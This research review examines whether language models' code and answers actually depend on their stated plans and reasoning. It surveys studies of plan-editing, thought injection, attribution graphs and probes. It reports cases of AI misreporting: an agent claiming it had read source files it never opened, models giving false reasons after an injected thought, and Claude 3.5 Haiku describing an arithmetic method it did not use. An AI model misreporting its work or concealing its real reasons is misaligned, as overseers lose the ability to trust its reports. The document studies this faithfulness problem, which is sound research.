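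Of the 1,023 programs, 813 failed their tests. Four programmers with more than ten years' experience examined the reasoning behind 262 of these step by step and sorted the faults into types. Four students then labelled the other 551, with two working independently on each. Agreement was high, with a κ of 0.82 for the experts and averages above 0.7 for the pairs of students.

However, the experts could see the reference solutions and error messages, so they knew that the programs had failed. This may have made them more likely to find fault with the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1 on CoderEval, the reasoning is labeled correct for all 70 programs that passed the tests and faulty for all 160 that failed.

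| Reasoning and result | CoderEval | SWE-bench | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning, program passes | 170 | 15 | 185 |
| Correct reasoning, program fails | 12 | 44 | 56 |
| Faulty reasoning, program passes | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Faulty reasoning, program fails | 483 | 274 | 757 |

The paper's abstract states that 18.5% of programs with correct reasoning contained errors. The paper's table gives 56 of 241, or 23%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The abstract of the journal version, *Are They All Good?* (2026), still gives 18.5%. Either figure depends heavily on the mix of tasks, because 44 of the 56 failing programs come from SWE-bench. There, 75% of programs with correct reasoning failed, compared with 7% on CoderEval.

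Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to models not following their own reasoning, but a failed test doesn't establish that. A program may follow its plan and still fail because it contains a small mistake or doesn't fit the surrounding software, which seems especially likely on SWE-bench, where only 15 of the 333 programs passed. A program that abandoned its plan for another method that worked would also pass the tests, so they wouldn't reveal the departure.

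Of the 210 programs that passed, 25 (11.9%) came with faulty reasoning, and these are better evidence of departures from the plan. A program that carried out seriously wrong reasoning should normally fail, so the models probably corrected the fault while writing the code. Some of these mismatches may still be trivial, because the scheme counts redundant steps as faults, and those needn't make a program wrong.

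Hadhoud and colleagues examined a smaller sample of 22 contest plans from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. None of the seven plans that an expert judged incorrect led to a program that passed the full official tests, while 12 of the 15 judged correct did. Of the other three programs, two were too slow and one crashed.

### Counts from newer models

The newest direct count of how often code departs from the stated plan covers models small enough to run on a laptop, and no such count appears to cover the strongest models of late 2026. In *Décalage*, Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026) had four small models write C++ functions from public requirements documents, with three to six steps of reasoning before each function. The researchers then picked out the functions whose reasoning mentioned a check, such as making sure that an input was not empty, and searched the code for one.

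The search found no check in 66.5% of these functions when the prompt was ordinary, and in 50.1% when the prompt asked for secure code. Both figures exclude functions that were empty or contained only a placeholder comment. In one case, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B reasoned about using two named libraries to validate a web page and scan it for harmful content. The function it wrote contained only comments and a line that returned "true", so it would have approved any page.

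These rates could also be too high or too low. The search accepts any check, even one the reasoning didn't describe, and it could miss a check in a separate helper function. Mahmud and colleagues didn't compare this measure with human labels. Still, the reasoning carries some information about the code. With the secure prompt, 49.9% of the functions whose reasoning mentioned a check contained one, compared with 16.7% of the rest.

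For stronger models, the closest evidence comes from coding agents, which edit files and run commands over many steps. Nangia and colleagues asked agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 to speed up vLLM and SGLang, two systems for running language models. On vLLM, 82 of 156 attempts changed the right part of the software but either were more than 5% worse than a human expert's solution or failed to run. On SGLang, this happened in 16 of 60 attempts. The study inferred the agents' aims from the code they edited, so it measures poor execution rather than departures from a written plan.

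Programming agents also often struggle to follow the plans in their instructions, according to *From Plan to Action* (2026), which analyses 21,120 runs. These plans set out how to go about the work, so an agent could ignore its plan and still use the algorithm it had named.

Other studies compare agents' final reports with what the agents did. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) lists unsupported claims of completion among the recurring failures of agents that build other agents. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a security audit in which Claude Fable 5 told the user that it had read the full source code of a service, but according to the log it had opened only 41 of the 100 files. It had not opened three of the four files that contained planted defects, and it reported none of the defects.

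## Whether the code depends on the stated plan

A program can match its plan even if the plan didn't influence it. Suppose a model answers the same knapsack request many times. Its plan specifies a two-dimensional table in 95% of answers and a single row in the other 5%. Its code uses the two methods in the same proportions, but independently of the plan. Plan and code then both use the table in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of answers and the single row in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so they agree in 90.5% of answers.

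Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for chance agreement, is 0 in this example, but it can also mislead. Suppose half of the requests set a tight memory limit. With the limit, the plan and the code each use the single row 95% of the time. Without it, they each use the table 95% of the time, still independently of each other. They again agree in 90.5% of answers. Each method now accounts for half of all plans and half of all programs, so chance would produce only 50% agreement, and κ rises to 0.81. The plan still has no influence on the code, and the two agree more often than chance because the memory limit affects both.

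### Changing the plan to see if the code follows

A causal test keeps the request the same, changes the stated reasoning and checks whether the output changes accordingly. If the original plan says method A and an edited copy says method B, the effect of the edit is:

effect = P(code implements B | plan edited to say B) − P(code implements B | original plan)

Researchers can estimate both probabilities by generating many programs from each version of the plan. In the first example above, the code uses the single row 5% of the time with either version, so the effect is 0. If editing the plan raised that share from 5% to 90%, the effect would be 85 percentage points.

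Tests of this kind go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, in which Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited or cut short a model's reasoning to see whether its final answer changed. They found that the answer sometimes did not depend on the reasoning.

An edit to the plan has to change every sentence that describes the algorithm. If the plan now describes a single row but still lists O(nW) memory, code that builds a full table may be following the sentence the researcher forgot to change. The edited plan also has to be plausible. If a researcher replaces merge sort with bubble sort in a plan for sorting a million items, there is good reason to write merge sort anyway. An unchanged program would then show that the model departed from a bad plan, not that it ignores plans in general. The single-row and full-table knapsack methods make a fairer test because both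 are correct and have the same asymptotic running time.

Researchers can also cut off the end of the reasoning or delete a single step. Neither change will affect the output if the remaining text contains the same information. For example, a plan may mention a table in its opening line, its recurrence and its memory estimate, so it still describes a table if any one of these is deleted.

Researchers can also insert a thought that the model didn't write. The thought has to appear where the model's own reasoning would, or the model may treat it as a message from the user. Han, Lee and Do (2026) had this problem in *RFEval* with closed models, which often don't let outsiders edit their reasoning traces. When the researchers put the text in the conversation instead, the models frequently took it for user input.

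Editing a model's plan can change its code even when deleting the plan does not. Suppose the code uses the table 95% of the time with no plan or with a plan that names the table, but only 10% of the time when the plan names the single row. Deleting a plan that names the table doesn't change how often the code uses the table, while editing it to name the single row changes most of the programs. The model can follow the plan, but it would usually have written the same program without it.

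### Editing a trace of a running program

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) edited models' reasoning about code, though the models did not write programs. They used 788 short Python functions from the CRUXEval benchmark, in which a model predicts what a function returns for a given input. Each model listed the values of the variables after every line and then gave the answer.

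One of their examples is a function that adds 1 to x, stores the result as y and returns twice y. For an input of 3, the correct list has y = 4 and the answer is 8. The researchers changed y to 7 in the list and asked for the answer again. A model that relies on the list should answer 14. When a model's own list was wrong, they replaced it with a correct one. If the model relied on the list, its answer should then have changed to match.

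They ran the same kind of test on a chemistry grading task. The model marks each item on a checklist as true or false for a student's answer, and the grade is the number of true items. Changing one item from true to false should lower the grade by one. The table shows how often the six Qwen 3 models' answers followed from their own intermediate work and how often they followed from the edited version.

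| Model | Grading: own checklist | Grading: edited checklist | Code: own values | Code: edited values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 44% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 92% | 74% | 48% | 22% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 63% | 71% | 55% | 35% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 82% | 77% | 54% | 27% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 85% | 86% | 66% | 27% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 83% | 83% | 74% | 17% |

On the grading task, the two largest models followed an edited checklist about as often as their own. On the code task, the largest model had the most consistent answers before the edit and the least consistent after it. Someone who looked only at the answers from before the edit would have concluded that this model relied on its list of values more than the others did.

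The figures on the code task are probably low because the function stayed visible. A capable model can work out the answer from the code again, and 8 is the correct answer for the original function. A checklist is harder to bypass because the student's answer doesn't directly give the number of points. The low figures therefore show that these models can reach the answer without the list, but the models may still have used the list when they first wrote it.

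Telling the models to trust the edited text made little difference on the code task. One prompt called the edited text "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH", but the share of functions for which Qwen 3 8B was consistent both before and after the edit stayed at 30%.

The gap almost disappeared when the models had to pass the list of values to a tool that calculated the answer. Somov and colleagues infer that capable models had been bypassing the list on the code task, whereas on other tasks much of the inconsistency came from difficulty with the calculation. However, the tool version is also much easier, because the model only has to copy the edited text. The result shows that models can pass on an edited list accurately, but it provides little evidence of how they reach an answer on their own.

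Models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. This could mean wrong reasoning spreads more easily than right reasoning. But the researchers could make corrections only where the model had gone wrong, and those problems were probably harder.

### Injecting a thought

Injected thoughts can have much larger effects when the question has no single correct answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open-weight models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They chose 50 questions for which one item, such as Einstein, appeared in more than 99% of the models' answers. They then injected a thought into the reasoning trace with an instruction to leave that item out.

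Some of these thoughts contained a plausible reason to avoid Einstein, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. Others contained an extreme reason, that he was human and the model hated humans. The researchers generated 100 answers per question for each model and condition, then asked why the item was missing. They counted a reply as disclosure if it presented the injected reason as the model's own.

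| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item included, no injection | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Item included, plausible reason | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Item included, extreme reason | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Plausible reason disclosed | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |
| Extreme reason disclosed | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |

The thoughts reduced the share of answers that included the item by 56 to 93 percentage points. When the models didn't disclose the reason, they usually gave an unrelated one, such as wanting a wider range of scientific fields.

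The disclosure rates may be somewhat too low. Hao and colleagues say the follow-up question was for answers that had changed, but they report 30,000 follow-ups, the total number of answers with an injected thought. If they also asked why Einstein was missing from lists that included him, those replies could hardly have disclosed anything. This would matter most for DeepSeek-R1, whose answers most often kept the item despite the injected thought. It can't explain most of the Qwen models' failures to disclose, because their answers nearly always left the item out.

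Like these thoughts, a coding plan such as "I will use a single row" directly states what the output should contain. If two methods work equally well, nothing in the request would make the model return to its usual one. But Hao and colleagues did not test code, and most programming problems rule out far more answers than a request for great scientists does.

Han and colleagues included code in 861 of their 7,186 tasks. For every task, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible argument with a flaw that led to a wrong answer. The researchers put this argument at the start of the reasoning of 12 open-weight models and let them continue. A model passed if it followed the argument to the wrong answer, or if it identified the flaw and rejected the argument. It failed if it changed its position without explanation, or if the argument affected neither its reasoning nor its answer.

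The models failed in 49.7% of cases, mostly because they changed position without explanation, and the failures were concentrated in mathematics and code. The result for code needs some caution, because Han and colleagues judged each program only by whether it passed the public tests. Sound reasoning followed by a small coding mistake would therefore count as an unexplained change of position, even if the program used the method the reasoning described.

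### Removing part of the reasoning

The effects look much smaller when researchers remove reasoning instead of changing its content. In *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,464 reasoning traces from four open-weight models working on two sets of Python exercises and a set of real bugs. They gave each trace, either whole or cut short, to Qwen3-32B with its own reasoning switched off, and asked it to write the program. Because the same model wrote every program, differences in the results came from the traces.

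Keeping only the first half of a trace produced no statistically significant drop in the number of correct programs. On the HumanEval Pro exercises, complete traces from Qwen3-32B itself led to correct programs for 76.8% of the tasks, compared with 74.2% for halved traces. On the MBPP Pro exercises, the figures were 70.1% and 69.5%.

This is weak evidence that the second half of the trace has no influence. In separate runs, Qwen3-32B solved 71.1% of the HumanEval Pro tasks without any trace, so the complete trace added only about six percentage points. Half of the trace gave roughly half of that gain. The pass rate also fell in seven of the eight combinations of model and exercise set, although none of the drops was significant on its own. The bug-fixing results are even weaker evidence, since no version of the traces led to correct repairs for more than 8.7% of the bugs.

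Other results from the same experiment suggest that the traces did influence the programs. On MBPP Pro, Qwen3-32B solved 68.1% of the tasks without a trace but 66.0% with complete traces from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which itself scored 65.8%. On both exercise sets, when Qwen3-32B was given complete traces from any of the four models, it scored within 0.6 percentage points of the model that wrote them. Qwen3-32B evidently used the traces' content, including their mistakes.

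A model may simply copy its final code from a draft in its reasoning trace. In one trace from Huang and colleagues, the 7,430 tokens of reasoning before a 12-line solution already contained the complete function. Copying makes the program depend on the trace, but not necessarily on a plan in words. Pass rates also can't be used to detect a switch from one correct method to another, since both methods pass.

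Deleting individual steps has a similar weakness. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence at a time from models' reasoning on six kinds of question, none of them about programming. On school mathematics problems, Kimi-K2.5 got 2% right without written reasoning and 96% with it. Yet removing a single sentence changed its answer only 1.4% of the time, compared with 87.5% for OpenAI's o4-mini.

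Basu and Chakraborty conclude that Kimi-K2.5's reasoning supports its answers, but that the individual steps are interchangeable. When they gave the model just one sentence of its reasoning, it still reached the same answer 91% of the time. The sentences may instead have repeated the decisive information, or the model may have solved the problem again from the question. In either case, the small effect of removing one sentence is weak evidence of how much the answer depended on all of them together.

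### Putting a wrong idea in a repair plan

The most direct evidence about plans and code comes from *Poison Valleys*, in which Skarich (2026) deliberately gave models wrong ideas about how to repair a program. The study used 1,844 requests and two repair tasks, with a different group of three models for each task. Every request in the main comparison included an explanation of the bug and a plan for fixing it. The wrong idea was sometimes in the explanation, with a correct plan, and sometimes in the plan, with a correct explanation.

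One task was to find the cheapest routes from several depots, where the roads a vehicle may use depend on its depot. A wrong plan was to run an ordinary search and then reject any routes that broke the rules. This fails because an ordinary search keeps only the cheapest route to each junction. If that route comes from a depot whose vehicles can't continue, the search has already discarded a more expensive route from a depot whose vehicles could.

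The other task concerned a queue of jobs stored on disk. The repaired program had to claim several jobs at once, or none if an error occurred.

| Task | Wrong explanation, correct plan | Correct explanation, wrong plan |
|---|---|---|
| Job queue | 59 of 270 programs failed (21.9%) | 145 of 265 failed (54.7%) |
| Routes | 101 of 189 failed (53.4%) | 156 of 188 failed (83.0%) |

The two conditions had slightly different mixes of models and wrong ideas. With the mix equalized, the failure rate was higher with a wrong plan than with a wrong explanation, by 32.2 percentage points for the queue and 28.9 for the routes. When the plan was already wrong, making the explanation wrong too added only 6.3 points for the queue and 2.2 for the routes.

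A higher failure rate could mean that models carried out the wrong plan or that contradictory instructions confused them. The kinds of failure help distinguish the two. One wrong plan for the queue was to change each claimed job back to "ready" after an error. The jobs end up in the right state, but other programs can see them as claimed in the meantime. Of the 25 programs that models wrote from this plan, two passed all the checks and the other 23 failed only the checks for what other programs could see, as one would expect if the models had followed the plan.

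Other plans had less predictable results. One told the model to delete the claimed jobs after an error and add them again as new entries, which should have lost their original identities. About a quarter of the programs passed all the checks, and most of the failures were not the kind the plan should have caused, so some models must have changed or replaced the plan. The effect also depended heavily on the model, ranging on the queue task from a 3.8-point fall in failures to a 45.1-point rise.

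The researcher supplied the plans, so the models may have treated them as instructions. A plan that a model writes for itself might influence its code less. Skarich inspected only 12 of the programs by hand. Eleven contained a substantial change related to the idea in question, but the sample was too small and selective to show how often models adopted a plan.

### Did bad plans make GPT-4o worse?

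If a model's code follows its plan, asking it to plan first could make the code worse when the plan is bad. Jha and Jha use this to explain why GPT-4o's score on their contest problems fell from 46.0% to 36.8% when it had to write a plan and a proof first. They call this effect "context poisoning".

The drop is probably too large to be chance, although each prompt was run only once. Formatting errors and truncated answers can't account for most of it. Only six of GPT-4o's programs failed to compile after planning, and if all six had passed, it would still have solved only 122 problems, down from 145. Wrong answers made up 183 of its 199 failures, and these could come from a flawed method or from mistakes in coding a sound one.

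The overall pass rate can hide the effects of planning. With planning, Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass rate barely changed, but the number of programs that failed to compile rose from 9 to 31, partly because long plans sometimes used up the 2,048-token limit. Its other failures fell from 110 to 84. Planning may therefore have improved Claude's algorithms while leaving fewer tokens for the code.

Jha and Jha consider the effect on GPT-4o strongest for greedy algorithms, which make the best immediate choice at each step and need a proof that this leads to the best overall result. After planning, GPT-4o solved 13 of 45 greedy problems, its lowest score in any category, but only two fewer than in graphs, the next lowest. Jha and Jha don't report its score on the greedy problems without planning, so it is unclear whether planning lowered its score more on these problems than on others.

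They also didn't count how many plans were wrong or replace any of them with correct ones. The problems are old enough to have been in both models' training data, so GPT-4o might reproduce a solution it had seen when asked only for code, and be less likely to do so when asked for a proof. Planning would then lower the score even if the plans contained no errors.

Hadhoud and colleagues provide a better test because they compared the same models with no plan, with plans the models wrote themselves, and with an expert's explanation of the solution.

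| Model | No plan | Own plan | Expert's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.2% | 3.6% | 13.3% |
| o3 | 51.8% | 45.8% | 63.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.0% | 31.3% | 59.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 21.7% | 30.1% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.9% | 45.8% | 43.4% |
| Average of 19 models | 23.2% | 23.1% | 37.7% |

GPT-4o did worse with its own plan and better with the expert's, as Jha and Jha's explanation would predict. If having any plan were the problem, the expert's plan should have hurt too. However, the percentages represent only 6, 3 and 11 of 83 problems. Of the 19 models, ten solved fewer problems with their own plans, eight solved more and one solved the same number, so planning first doesn't generally make models worse.

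None of the seven incorrect plans in the expert-checked sample led to a program that passed, which is also consistent with the code depending on the plan. But a model would probably write both a bad plan and a bad program for a problem that is too hard for it, even if the plan had no effect on the program.

Swapping plans between models gets around this difficulty, because the problem and the model writing the code stay the same. Hadhoud and colleagues gave plans from stronger models to three open-weight models. Each did at least as well with every borrowed plan as with its own, and often much better, so good plans clearly can improve code. The experiment provides weaker evidence that bad plans damage it. The same three models did slightly worse with their own plans than with none, by 2.4 to 6 percentage points.

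Together with Skarich's results, this makes Jha and Jha's explanation plausible for at least some of the problems that GPT-4o solved only without planning. Confirming it would require correcting GPT-4o's plans for those problems and seeing whether the programs then passed. Because instructions on how to solve a problem can mislead the model writing the code, *Review Beats Planning* (2026) has one model write the program without a plan and another then look for bugs in it.

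### What could explain a change of method

These experiments are evidence against the idea that code generally ignores the plan, but the code in a particular answer still might, especially on a textbook problem such as knapsack. A model that can write the code from the request alone is like the Qwen models that could work out an answer from the visible function.

Silent revision is also more credible because models in *RFEval* often changed position without explaining why, and some in *Poison Valleys* wrote working programs from faulty plans. In both cases, though, the models had an error to correct. A plan for a two-dimensional table contains no error, so a model would need some other reason to abandon it, such as saving memory. If the model stated a reason, the change would be an acknowledged correction, but that reason might not be the real one. The models that left out Einstein often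 gave reasons unrelated to the thought that had changed their answers.

One way to test whether the model silently revised its plan or never used it is to edit the plan to name a method the model rarely chooses for this problem, such as a function that calls itself and stores its results. If the code switched to that method, the plan must have some influence, and something else probably overrode the original plan for a table. If the code kept using a single row, the plan probably had little influence on it. Changing the plan from a table to a single row wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because the code already uses a single row and would probably stay the same in both.

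A smaller edit can test whether the model is blending familiar solutions. The researcher could change the plan to use a single row and, in half of the copies, add that the loop over capacities must run downward. If upward loops became rarer in those copies, the model was following the plan where it was specific and using familiar code where it wasn't. If they remained just as common, the error would more likely come from the familiar code itself, and a more detailed plan wouldn't prevent it.

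## What measurements inside the model show

Editing a plan can show that the code depends on it, but not how the network gets from the plan to the code. Researchers study this by measuring the network's internal activity. The clearest mismatch they have found between a model's stated method and its computation is in addition, not programming.

### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024. They asked it for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1" and then added the tens, which is the method schools teach.

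The measurements suggest that the model instead used two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other found the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The model's account resembles the second path in that both combine 6 and 9, but neither path carries a 1.

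This is a cleaner test than asking a model which algorithm its code uses, because there is no program for the reply to describe. If the reply describes anything that happened, it describes the model's own calculation, which the researchers also measured.

### How an attribution graph supports this

The evidence for the two paths comes from an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the internal signals that contributed to an output. Lindsey and colleagues consider single neurons hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things, so they trained a second network to imitate part of the model's computation using 30 million *features*. Only a few features are active at any moment, and many respond to something a person can name. To see what the addition features respond to, they gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature.

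For a single prompt, the researchers then calculated how much each active feature contributed to the other features and to the output. They removed the weak contributions and grouped similar features by hand, which left the two paths. They also made a graph for the conversation in which the model explained itself. The same features had produced the 95 there, so the different wording hadn't made the model switch to carrying.

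A graph describes the imitation, so it offers only hypotheses about the real model. Researchers test these by suppressing or replacing a feature in the real model and checking whether the output changes as predicted. For instance, the feature for "6 plus 9" is also active in lists of references. Haiku predicted that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, apparently by adding 36 to 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

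Anthropic's researchers also suppressed the model's signal that the first number ends in 6 while it computed 36 + 59. This disabled the last-digit path, and the model answered 98. The size path stayed mostly intact, which is better evidence against carrying than the answer is. In the school method, the tens digit depends on the sum of the last digits, so disrupting the last-digit path should have disrupted the size path too. The answer alone doesn't rule out carrying, since 9 + 9 also carries a one.

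The method also misses a lot. The imitation is inexact, and the graph represents the difference as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The method takes the model's attention as given, so it can show what information reached a position in the text but not why the model attended to that information. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. A weak path that performs the carry could therefore exist alongside the two visible paths. Even then, the model's reply would be incomplete, because it doesn't mention estimating the size of the answer.

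The same technique can check working that a model writes before its answer. In one prompt, Haiku had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the user said they had got 4 by hand. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, which, according to the graph, it had obtained by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written working changed to arrive at the new one. In a similar problem with the square root of 64, Haiku wrote 8 whatever the user suggested. The written working looked alike in the two problems, but it was a real calculation only in the second. The researchers knew what they were looking for in both cases, and they acknowledge that an investigation without a prior guess would be harder.

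### One feature in a binary search

Attribution graphs have also been used to study programming, though only with a small model. In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma-2-2B-it write solutions to basic exercises in Python, Java and C++, and made a graph for each line of code. GPT-4o labelled each line as correct or incorrect. The researchers then tested whether a classifier could distinguish correct lines from incorrect ones using statistics about the graphs, such as the number of active features, how densely the graph was connected and how much influence came from error nodes.

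Given a random incorrect line and a random correct line, the classifier gives the incorrect one the higher error score 79.9% of the time in Python, 72.2% in C++ and 68.1% in Java. Guessing would give 50%, and the best alternative method reached 51.4% in Python. But a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the incorrect Python lines would also flag 78% of the correct ones. Results carried over weakly between languages, and a classifier trained on Java scored only 55.4% on Python.

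The labels may also have made the task easier. GPT-4o was told to mark every line after the first departure from the task as incorrect, so incorrect lines tend to come late in a program. The classifier could partly be detecting a line's position.

For one faulty program, He et al. also intervened. The program was supposed to perform binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range where it could be. It stored the ends of the range as `low` and `high`, and checked the item at the middle position, `mid`. If that item was too large, the program set `high = mid` instead of `high = mid - 1`. If the list contains only the number 5 and the target is 3, then `low`, `high` and `mid` are all 0, the faulty line leaves `high` at 0, and the loop never ends.

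The researchers traced the faulty line to one feature in the middle layers of the network. When they set that feature to zero and generated the code again, the model wrote `high = mid - 1` and finished a correct program.

This is good evidence that the feature influenced this line in this program, but much weaker evidence about what the feature represents. He and colleagues interpret it as a "greedy matching" heuristic, but it may simply make the text of another common version of binary search more likely. In that version, `high` starts one place past the end of the list, the loop runs only while `low < high`, and the line `high = mid` is correct. The faulty program may have blended the two versions, much as the upward loop in the knapsack example could have come from a blend. If the feature does make the other version's text more likely, suppressing it while the model writes that version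 should introduce a bug.

It is also unclear how often such a repair works. He and colleagues report further successes from strengthening features, but no success rate. If the two continuations were almost equally likely, suppressing some unrelated feature might also have changed which one the model produced. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a less encouraging result from a broader experiment, in which pushing a model's internal state towards "correct" code had a correction rate of 4.04% and a corruption rate of 14.66%.

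Neither version of the program can be compared with a stated algorithm, because the prompt told the model to output only code, without comments or explanations. The program was a binary search before and after the intervention, so the case concerns a mistake in carrying out a method, not the choice of method.

### When a model settles on an answer

If a model's choice of a one-row knapsack program were fixed before it began to describe a two-dimensional table, that description could not explain the choice. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of timing in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, although none of their tasks involved code. They gave nine open-weight models questions from seven benchmarks covering mathematics, logic, planning, general knowledge and science.

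At the end of each reasoning step, the researchers took the network's *hidden state*, the numbers it passes from layer to layer, and converted it directly into probabilities for the next token. They counted the model as committed to the correct answer if that answer's probability was above 30%, then checked whether the answer had appeared in the text so far. The internal signal and the text agreed at 61.9% of steps on average. Agreement varied greatly by task. It was 91.4% for Llama 3.1 8B on one logic benchmark and 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning benchmark.

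Li and colleagues labelled 58.0% of 168,302 mismatch events "confabulated", meaning that the internal signal barely changed during the step. They use the word to describe timing and don't claim that the model invented anything. In one large sample, 68.4% of mismatched steps fit more than one label.

The figure is easy to misread because a trace that sets out correct working and gives the answer at the end could count as mismatched for most of its length, even if every sentence in it were true. The "confabulated" label also seems to cover more than early commitment. In 85% of the events with that label, the study didn't detect the signal locking onto the answer at least two steps before the text stated it.

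Li and colleagues have better evidence that many of these steps contributed little to the answer. Accuracy barely changed when they replaced the text of steps that fitted only the confabulated label, whereas replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. In another test, cutting a trace off at such a step gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it off at a random step. That comparison is less convincing because steps that follow a commitment may come later, when the trace already contains more of the working.

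It isn't obvious how to apply the measurement to code, because an algorithm is spread over many lines, whereas the answer to a logic question can be a single token. But some choices show up early. A knapsack program that begins `dp = [0]` is creating a row, and one that begins `dp = [[0]` is creating a table. A researcher could cut off the plan after each sentence, make the model start the program immediately, and see when its choice between a row and a table stops changing.

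### How far along a chain the steps still matter

A model may also stop depending on its reasoning partway through. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, changed one reasoning step at a time, deleted everything after it and measured the effect on the model's confidence. If m is the margin by which the model prefers the correct answer to the strongest wrong one, the score for a step is:

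score = 100 × (m with the original reasoning − m with the changed step) / |m with the original reasoning|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75. A negative score means the model became more confident in the correct answer after the researchers damaged its reasoning.

The researchers tested three models on 100 examples each of bracket matching, logic and school mathematics. One, DeepSeek-Coder, specialises in programming, but none of the tasks involved writing code. The table shows the step at which a change had the largest average effect.

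| Task | Steps in chain | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Brackets | 12 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| Logic | 16 | 16 | 16 | 11 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that the influence of reasoning peaks 70–85% of the way through a chain and that later steps contribute little, but the peaks they report range from 63% to 100%. On the logic task, influence peaks at the last step for two of the three models, so the conclusion about later steps cannot apply to them.

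Small effects are hard to interpret, as in the experiments that removed reasoning, because the steps before the changed one may already have contained enough to reach the answer. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest replacing a step while keeping the rest.

The models differed widely on the same task. On the logic questions, Gemma was right 99% of the time, but its average score was −52.5, so its written reasoning apparently interfered with an answer it could reach without it. DeepSeek-Coder scored 84.3 and Llama 20.6, according to the paper's tables (the text swaps these two scores). If the same is true of coding, a finding that one model's code depends on its plan may not hold for another model.

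Gemma's hidden states contained information about brackets that the model didn't turn into right answers. A simple classifier could read the number of open brackets from those states with 82% accuracy, yet Gemma answered none of the bracket questions correctly.

### Looking for the choice of algorithm

A *probe* is a classifier that reads information from a model's hidden states. A probe for algorithm choice would predict, before the model writes any code, whether it will write merge sort or bubble sort, or whether its program will take O(n log n) or O(n²) time. If the probe predicted a single row while the stated plan described a table, that would be evidence from inside the model that the code never used the plan. No published study appears to have tried this, although several have tried something similar.

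Most measurements inside the model predict whether its code will work. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tested Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 444 programming tasks. When a task the model would solve was paired with one it would fail, a probe applied before the model had written anything ranked the solvable task higher in 88% of cases. Prompt length explained only part of this result. But models are more likely to write faulty programs for hard problems, so the probe may have detected the problem's difficulty rather than a program the model had already planned.

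Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, probed two models as they edited real software. The probes predicted whether the code would run and pass its tests, with some success up to about 25 steps ahead. The researchers take this as a sign that the models anticipate programs they haven't written yet. But a typical run had 52 steps and only two edits, so the program 25 steps ahead was probably often the same as the current one.

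*Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) examines algorithms more directly, using probes to test whether a model represents which one performs best on a given optimisation problem. The best algorithm is a fact about the problem, so a model could represent it and still write code that uses a different one.

To isolate the model's own choice of algorithm, researchers need cases where the task stays the same but the algorithm changes. Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026) collected many such cases in *The Invisible Lottery* by varying incidental parts of the prompt across 46,535 runs and classifying the algorithms in the resulting code. When the task was to visit every item in a tree-shaped data structure, 0% of programs used recursion (a function that calls itself) if the prompt stressed memory, compared with 89% if it stressed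 readability.

Even team names, project codes and colour themes shifted the choice of algorithm by 26 percentage points on average. The median shift was zero, however, and some of the effect is noise because each condition had only five runs. When such a cue changes the algorithm, an explanation that mentions only the size of the input leaves out a cause. A probe that could predict the choice across these prompts would be detecting information beyond the task.

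The timing of a probe would matter too. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) places its probes, which also predict correctness, at the first token of the answer, the first token of code, the last token of code and the end. Probes for algorithm choice at the first two positions would show whether the choice was readable before the model wrote its plan or only afterward.

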